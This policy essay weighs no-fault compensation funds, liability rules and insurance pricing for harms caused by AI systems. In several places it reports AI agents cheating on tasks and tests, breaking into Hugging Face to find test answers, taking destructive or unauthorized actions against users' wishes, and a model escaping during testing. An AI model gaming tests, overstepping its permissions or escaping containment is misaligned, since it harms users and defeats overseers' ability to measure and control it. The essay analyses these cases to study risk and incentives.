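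*Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie, 2025) uses the theory to argue for a fund. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumor even though the developer, the hospital and the doctor all took proper care. The patient has been harmed, but nobody has breached a duty to them, so Sie thinks tort law should offer no remedy, and that making the developer strictly liable would distort a body of law that is about wrongs. Sie would instead compensate the patient through a no-fault program modeled on the one for vaccines.

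This is a coherent reason to have a fund for harms that nobody wrongfully caused. It doesn't justify barring lawsuits by patients who were wronged, and civil recourse theory seems to count against doing so. The vaccine program partly avoids the conflict because people can still sue afterward, though not over a vaccine's design. A medical AI fund that copied the restriction on design claims would rule out many of the claims patients might want to bring against a developer.

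Sie also wants to keep liability from deterring developers, because medical AI has large benefits. A flat tax like the one on vaccines would do that, but it gives developers only a weak incentive to make their products safer. Strict regulation makes up for this with vaccines, but medical AI is not regulated as strictly. The Food and Drug Administration requires large trials for vaccines, but it clears most medical AI without them because the product resembles a device already on the market.

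By contrast, Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that manufacturers and deployers should bear the cost of all physical injuries from their AI systems, regardless of fault, because they can prevent those injuries at the lowest cost. Sie would object that this isn't tort law. But American courts already impose strict liability for blasting and some other dangerous activities, and a patient may care less about whether a rule counts as tort law than about whether the next scan is safer.

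In medicine, giving up lawsuits might reduce deterrence only slightly. Harvard researchers who examined New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI makes negligence law even less suitable for medical errors. A fund that charged developers for the injuries their systems caused could easily improve on that rate of claims, but Sie's model is a program that doesn't charge this way.

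Others who write about civil recourse question whether victims must bring the case themselves. Dagan and Dorfman (2022), in *From Civil Recourse to Class Action*, suggest that other procedures may sometimes be enough to do justice. *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* objects that Goldberg and Zipursky don't explain why the law leaves it to victims to sue. If a public body can hold a company to account on a victim's behalf, a fund could do so too.

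### Keeping part of the right to sue

**Exceptions for the worst conduct.** Most states let workers sue an employer that injured them intentionally, and some define intent broadly. A New Jersey employer disabled a machine's safety guard by tying it up, and released it only when government inspectors came. After the machine crushed a worker's hand, the state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that a jury could treat this as an intentional wrong. Texas lets the families of workers killed through gross negligence seek punitive damages, even from an employer that carries workers' compensation insurance.

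No study seems to have measured whether these exceptions make employers more careful. They should discourage flagrant conduct, but they do nothing about ordinary carelessness. They can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, because gross negligence usually depends on what the company knew. The law could counter this by treating a failure to run required tests as gross negligence. Legislatures can also narrow the exceptions. West Virginia's highest court allowed more lawsuits in 1978, in the case of a worker who lost part of his hand to an unguarded saw, but the legislature tightened the rule five years later.

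After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the families of those killed could accept money from a federal fund or sue the airlines and others. About 97 percent chose the fund. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield surveyed people who had faced this choice and found in 2008 that many had struggled with it because they also wanted information and someone to be held responsible. None of the few families who sued got a trial over who was to blame.

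In Texas, severe injuries fell at companies that left workers' compensation and became open to lawsuits, though perhaps because the companies rejected more claims. This is better evidence about safety incentives than the September 11 fund, which provides none because it used taxpayers' money. If an AI fund let victims choose between its offer and a lawsuit, those with strong evidence of wrongdoing would be the most likely to sue, so the developers who most deserved to be sued would still face that threat. But victims can't choose sensibly without knowing what the developer did, so the fund could give them its technical findings along with its offer.

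A fund or insurer can pay victims before a dispute over fault is settled, then recover the money from the company responsible. France's asbestos fund, set up in 2000, pays victims promptly and can then pursue an employer that committed an "inexcusable fault". Germany's workplace insurers can recover their costs from an employer that caused an injury through gross negligence.

Suppose the fund in the invented example charges a flat levy but recovers its full payment from the developer in half of all claims. The precaution would then save the developer about $2 million instead of $0.67 million, as much as it would with experience rating at a credibility of 0.5. The fund could recover the money after a single accident, so it wouldn't need years of claims. The estimate assumes that the precaution prevents provable and unprovable cases equally, and that the developer can pay.

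There is little evidence on whether companies become safer when a fund sues them to recover what it paid victims, and France's asbestos fund has recovered only a small part of its payments. A fund may also be reluctant to sue the companies that finance it, especially if they own it. It would be better to give the power to sue to a public body with its own budget. Unlike an injured person who needs money immediately, that body could refuse a secret settlement and publish the developer's documents.

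## Can premiums be set for rare or catastrophic AI harms?

An insurer can base premiums on a developer's own record when harms are small and frequent. A catastrophe may happen once in several decades or never, so an insurer would have to rely on tests, inspections or expert judgment, and nobody yet knows how to set a reliable premium from these. American nuclear operators partly avoid this problem by promising to share the costs after a disaster, but an AI catastrophe could cost more than any industry or government could pay.

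### How many claims make a record reliable?

Accident counts depend partly on luck. A firm that can expect 100 accidents over three years will usually have between 90 and 110, while a firm that can expect four may easily have two or six. If accidents happen independently, the typical gap between the actual and expected number is the square root of the expected number, which is 10 for the first firm and 2 for the second.

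A classical actuarial rule gives a firm's record full credibility only if its claims have a 90 percent chance of falling within 5 percent of the expected number, n. Ninety percent of outcomes lie within 1.645 typical gaps, so the rule requires 1.645 × √n to be no more than 0.05 × n. That works out at n = (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. A firm with fewer gets partial credibility:

Z = √(n / 1,082)

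| Claims expected in the rating period | Credibility (Z) |
|---|---|
| 1,082 | 1 |
| 720 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 (one event a decade, three-year period) | 0.02 |

These figures are optimistic because the rule ignores differences in claim size. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the average claim, full credibility requires ten times as many claims.

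In the earlier invented example, the developer profited from its $3 million precaution only if the credibility of its claims record reached about 0.87, which would require about 820 claims in three years. With one expected event a decade, experience rating would make the precaution worth only $45,000 more to the developer than a flat levy would.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 10 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careful one has a 2 percent chance. The careless developer has a 73 percent chance of getting through three years without a disaster, compared with 94 percent for the careful one. If an insurer initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careless or careful, three years without a disaster would raise its estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

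The classical rule may set credibility too low. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann showed in 1967 that credibility should also depend on how much firms' true accident rates differ. If some developers are far more dangerous than others, a single accident is strong evidence about the developer that had it. If the standard deviation of developers' true accident rates is as large as the average rate, Bühlmann's method gives the developer with one expected event a decade a credibility of 0.23 instead of 0.02. The precaution would then save that developer about $1.3 million, still less than half of what it costs. The insurer would also need to know how much developers differ, which it could hardly learn from five firms with almost no disasters between them.

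### Small harms that happen often

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, 622 of them involving destructive actions. About 79 percent of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 percent describe severe harm. If five developers had equal shares of these reports, each would have about 720, enough for a credibility (the weight given to a developer's own record when setting its premium) of 0.82. With only the severe reports, each would have 24 and a credibility of 0.15.

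These are complaints that users posted online, not insurance claims. Nobody verified them, and an AI model sorted them into categories. A popular model will also attract more complaints than a less used one, so a fund would have to divide each model's claims by its use, as workers' compensation insurers divide claims by payroll. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is stricter. It lists only documented cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and it has 44 of them.

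A fund could therefore use experience rating for deleted files or unauthorized purchases. But a good record on small harms may not mean a low risk of catastrophe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a model that never deletes the wrong file might still help someone make a biological weapon.

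### Diseases that appear after the employer has gone

Occupational disease is the closest thing in workers' compensation to a slow, hard-to-trace AI harm. A coal miner might breathe dust for 25 years at four different mines and become seriously ill after the last one has closed. Doctors can't tell which mine's dust made the miner ill. A mine that cleaned up its air today might see fewer claims in 20 years, but its insurer would base its premium on claims from the past three years.

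State programs dealt with this badly. Early laws often covered only accidents, and some later ones set claim deadlines that passed before a slow disease could appear. Many states made the last employer that exposed the worker pay the whole bill. This rule spares a sick worker from dividing the blame among employers, but earlier employers pay nothing, and the last one has a reason to avoid hiring people who have already done years of dusty work. Leigh and Robbins found that state programs compensated only about 1 percent of deaths from occupational disease.

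In 1969, Congress set up a separate program for black lung, the miners' dust disease. Its rules make the cause easier to prove. If a miner worked underground for at least 15 years and has a totally disabling lung condition, the law presumes that black lung is responsible unless the mine operator proves otherwise. The operator that most recently employed the miner for at least a year normally pays.

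A federal trust fund, created in 1978, pays when officials can't identify a responsible operator or the operator can't pay. A coal tax finances the fund, at $1.10 a ton for underground mines and 55 cents a ton for surface mines, capped at 4.4 percent of the sale price. Underground mines pay the same rate regardless of how dusty they are.

The fund has borrowed heavily from the Treasury, partly because operators went bankrupt before their miners' claims came due. GAO reported in 2020 that three bankruptcies had shifted about $865 million of liabilities to the fund. The government had let one of the bankrupt companies, Alpha Natural Resources, insure itself with $12 million of collateral. Officials later estimated its liabilities at $494 million.

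The 1969 law also limited dust in mines, and the disease became much rarer among long-serving miners over the next three decades. It then became more common again, and David Blackley and colleagues reported in 2018 that about one in five central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years' experience had it. The tax was in force during the later part of the decline and during the return, so it can't explain either.

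An AI fund could adopt the presumption of causation. It should also collect money for harms that emerge slowly while a model is still in use, because a startup may no longer exist by the time its customers discover the damage.

### Premiums based on tests

Tests can produce data much faster than accidents. An evaluator can run an agent through the same task thousands of times before anyone deploys it. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" because claims data from older models go out of date quickly, as the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

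The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, is one possible source of such scores. Among other things, it measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The two Google models differ so much that a fund should probably set a rate for each model rather than each company.

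Cheating may be a better warning of disaster than most small faults. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. InternetUA also reports that Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley (2026) makes a similar connection in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

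Suppose a fund charged $1 million a year for each percentage point of a model's cheating rate. A developer that cut the rate from 8 to 4 percent would immediately start saving $4 million a year, without waiting years for its claims to fall. The $1 million is an invented figure, and to set a real charge, the fund would need to know how much harm an extra percentage point of cheating causes. It could estimate this for everyday harms by comparing cheating rates with claims from thousands of businesses that use agents, but for catastrophes it would have no claims to compare.

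**Training to the test.** A developer might also lower its score without making its model safer. If it could spend $200,000 training a model to stop cheating in the 25 scenarios but not elsewhere, it would collect the $4 million discount and its customers would be no better off. Companies in other industries have done similar things. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In 2018, federal prosecutors charged managers at a Kentucky coal company with faking dust samples meant to protect miners from black lung.

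Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data. This helps, but a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see the questions when a tester sends them. A fund could change the scenarios regularly and compare test results with logs of real use. It could also make a developer repay its discount if the model later behaved much worse with customers.

Models can also cheat on tests. NIST evaluators reviewed old test records and confirmed by hand that agents had solved some tasks using information they would not have had in a realistic setting. The evaluators warned that their search could have missed other cases. An insurer that relied on scores from such tests might misjudge what a model can do and therefore how much harm it could cause.

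### How nuclear operators share the cost of a disaster

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 avoids some of the pricing problem by collecting most of the money after an accident. As of July 2025, each American nuclear site had to carry $500 million of liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together with the site's own insurance, this provides $15.5 billion, which a 5 percent surcharge can raise to about $16.3 billion.

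The operator's liability ends there, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In return for this limit, reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. In 2024, Congress extended the arrangement to the end of 2065.

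No accident at a US nuclear plant has used up the site's own insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

The shared layer gives a careless operator little reason to improve. If an accident caused $10.5 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the rest, about $105 million per reactor. The company whose reactor failed would pay the same per reactor as every other company, so a company with one reactor would pay about 1 percent of the harm. It has other reasons to be careful, because it would also lose a valuable power plant and both the government and its insurers inspect it.

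Five AI developers sharing a loss equally would each pay 20 percent, which is a much stronger incentive. But they might all have to raise the money when it is hardest to do so. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that a serious AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall sharply. Price-Anderson protects reactor owners from a sudden bill by limiting payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Because of that limit, victims of the $10.5 billion accident could wait more than four years for the last of the money.

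The cap also looks low compared with damages from the worst nuclear accident of recent decades, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Damages to the public exceed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, while a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the difference a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay for the full risk they create. Supporters say victims can count on being paid, which they could not if they had to sue a bankrupt power company.

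### Trout's plan for liability and insurance

Trout would adapt the nuclear system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law would define these events, for example by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or a threat to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for the harm up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, even if a deployer or supplier had contributed to the harm.

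If one firm is responsible, victims know whom to claim from, and an insurer doesn't have to pay under several customers' policies for the same disaster. But the deployer then loses its financial reason to be careful. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent catastrophes more cheaply, and that deployers can do less to prevent them as models become more autonomous. That is plausible when a model escapes during testing, but less so when a power company gives an AI agent control of its grid without a way to switch it off.

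Bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose, so a liability limit need not make developers more careless. A limit well above a developer's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave more at stake than unlimited liability that the developer could never pay. Trout doubts that raising the limit much above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects it would mainly lead developers to do less.

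He also thinks compulsory cover would correct for optimism. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and unless they had to pay premiums for that risk, they would outcompete developers with a more realistic view.

With so few past events, insurers would have to work out how a catastrophe could happen and estimate the chance of each step. Suppose an insurer thinks a model has a 2 percent yearly chance of escaping from a test, a 5 percent chance of then reaching critical systems, and a 10 percent chance of then causing $50 billion of damage. The chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. Better containment that halved the chance of escape would cut the expected loss to $2.5 million. The developer can use the calculation to see which step to fix, but if each estimate is wrong by a factor of three in the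 same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27.

### Asking experts to set the price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee for each training run. The scheme would be compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it). A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $10 million.

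Experts could lie or answer carelessly, and their errors might never be exposed. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30 percent choose "1 in 1,000" and the group had predicted 15 percent, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an expert who thinks the rest are answering honestly should expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

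Developers would have a reason to report low risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. The method can reward honest answers, but those answers will still produce the wrong price if the experts all share the same mistaken belief about a technology that has never caused a catastrophe. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

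The survey questions matter as much as the payments. The government once charged nuclear plants for the indemnity it provided, basing the fee on their maximum power output. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. Yet in his sample question, he asks only how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the fee were based on the answers, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large models. To prevent this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and outside experts would need to know enough about them to answer.

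The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would add money when several developers backed the same project. Under the standard formula, four developers that gave $1 million each would produce a $16 million project, while a single developer that gave $4 million would get no extra money. This favors research that helps the whole industry, which no developer has enough reason to fund alone.

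Gabriel Weil has instead proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk. If an escape like the one at OpenAI had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the developer would owe an extra $10 million even though the actual losses were minor. This would make near misses expensive while the developer could still pay. Trout objects that juries would have to guess at the probabilities, that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might spend the money on better lawyers. Trout's own survey also depends on guesses, but developers would know the price before they trained a model.

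### Insurers' AI exclusions

Some large insurers are excluding AI-related harm from their standard business policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to allow these exclusions in general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August. No insurer was selling replacement coverage under the states' normal approval rules.

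The exclusions often use standard wording from ISO, which drafts policy language for the industry. The broadest version excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as libel that arise from generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Joe Lam, who helped write the wording, says that without exclusions insurers might refuse to cover some businesses. In July it was unclear how many insurers would use the wording. Some may prefer to charge extra for AI risks, since almost every customer now uses the technology.

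Insurers have good reason to worry that many claims will arrive together. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers rely on the same AI model, and a fault in it would hurt them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments.

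Losing cover need not make businesses less careful. A firm that must itself pay for its AI agent's mistakes has more reason to supervise the agent, provided it has the money to pay. If it doesn't, the loss of cover leaves its victims worse off. Vague exclusions also lead to disputes, because so much ordinary work now involves AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

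Writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, Allen proposed four policy measures to build an insurance market that would speed up AI adoption. That aim can conflict with safety. Cheap cover encourages businesses to use AI, but if a subsidy makes it equally cheap for everyone, premiums no longer vary with risk, as with a flat levy.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying part of the federal program that shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Each year, the program requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. The same exercise for AI would show how much money a fund might need and which insurers depend too heavily on one model. It could help set the total premium but not each firm's share, because it would not show which developer was most likely to cause the disaster.

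The rest of the terrorism program is a poor model for deterrence. The government pays most of insurers' losses above a deductible and charges them nothing in advance. This does little to weaken deterrence of terrorism, because terrorists don't buy the insurance, but free cover for AI developers would go to the firms that create the risk.

**Catastrophe bonds.** Investors could also supply some of the money. A developer would pay them regular interest, and if a defined disaster happened, some or all of their investment would go to cover the losses. Because the money is set aside in advance, it would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. Investors who thought a developer was reckless would demand more interest, which would amount to risk rating by the market. But they would also want extra interest however careful the developer was, because, as AI Frontiers notes, their losses would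 probably come just as their AI shares were falling.

### Losses that nobody could pay for

| Size of the loss | Who could pay | What could reward care beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | An ordinary insurer or fund | Premiums based on past claims |
| **Up to about $20 billion** | Insurers or the richest developers | Premiums based on tests and inspections |
| **Tens or hundreds of billions** | The industry together, with government help | Fees before training and conditions of cover |
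| **Collapse of society or human extinction** | Nobody | Fees or limits before training |

The damage from a disaster can spread well beyond the people it directly hurts. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and a slowdown followed. A fund would probably compensate only the direct victims, so even a premium that accurately reflected the fund's expected payouts would leave out most of the cost.

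The prospect of paying afterward also can't deter developers from risking a large enough catastrophe. Trout points out that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against the risk of extinction. Nobody would be left to award or receive damages. Fees collected before training could still discourage a developer, because they don't depend on anyone surviving to make a claim.

A fee that reflected the full expected harm might be too large for anyone to pay. If each of roughly eight billion lives were valued at $10 million, somewhat less than the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $80 billion for a single training run. A one-in-a-billion chance would justify $80 million. No survey or test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the fee could be an effective ban or a minor expense, depending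 on which expert the government believed.

For rare or catastrophic AI harms, requiring particular safeguards is more practical than setting a premium. A compulsory fund could enforce this requirement by refusing cover to a developer that lacked secure computers for testing or a tested way to shut a model down. The fund would have to decide whether to provide cover before training began, because a model can escape before its developer releases it.
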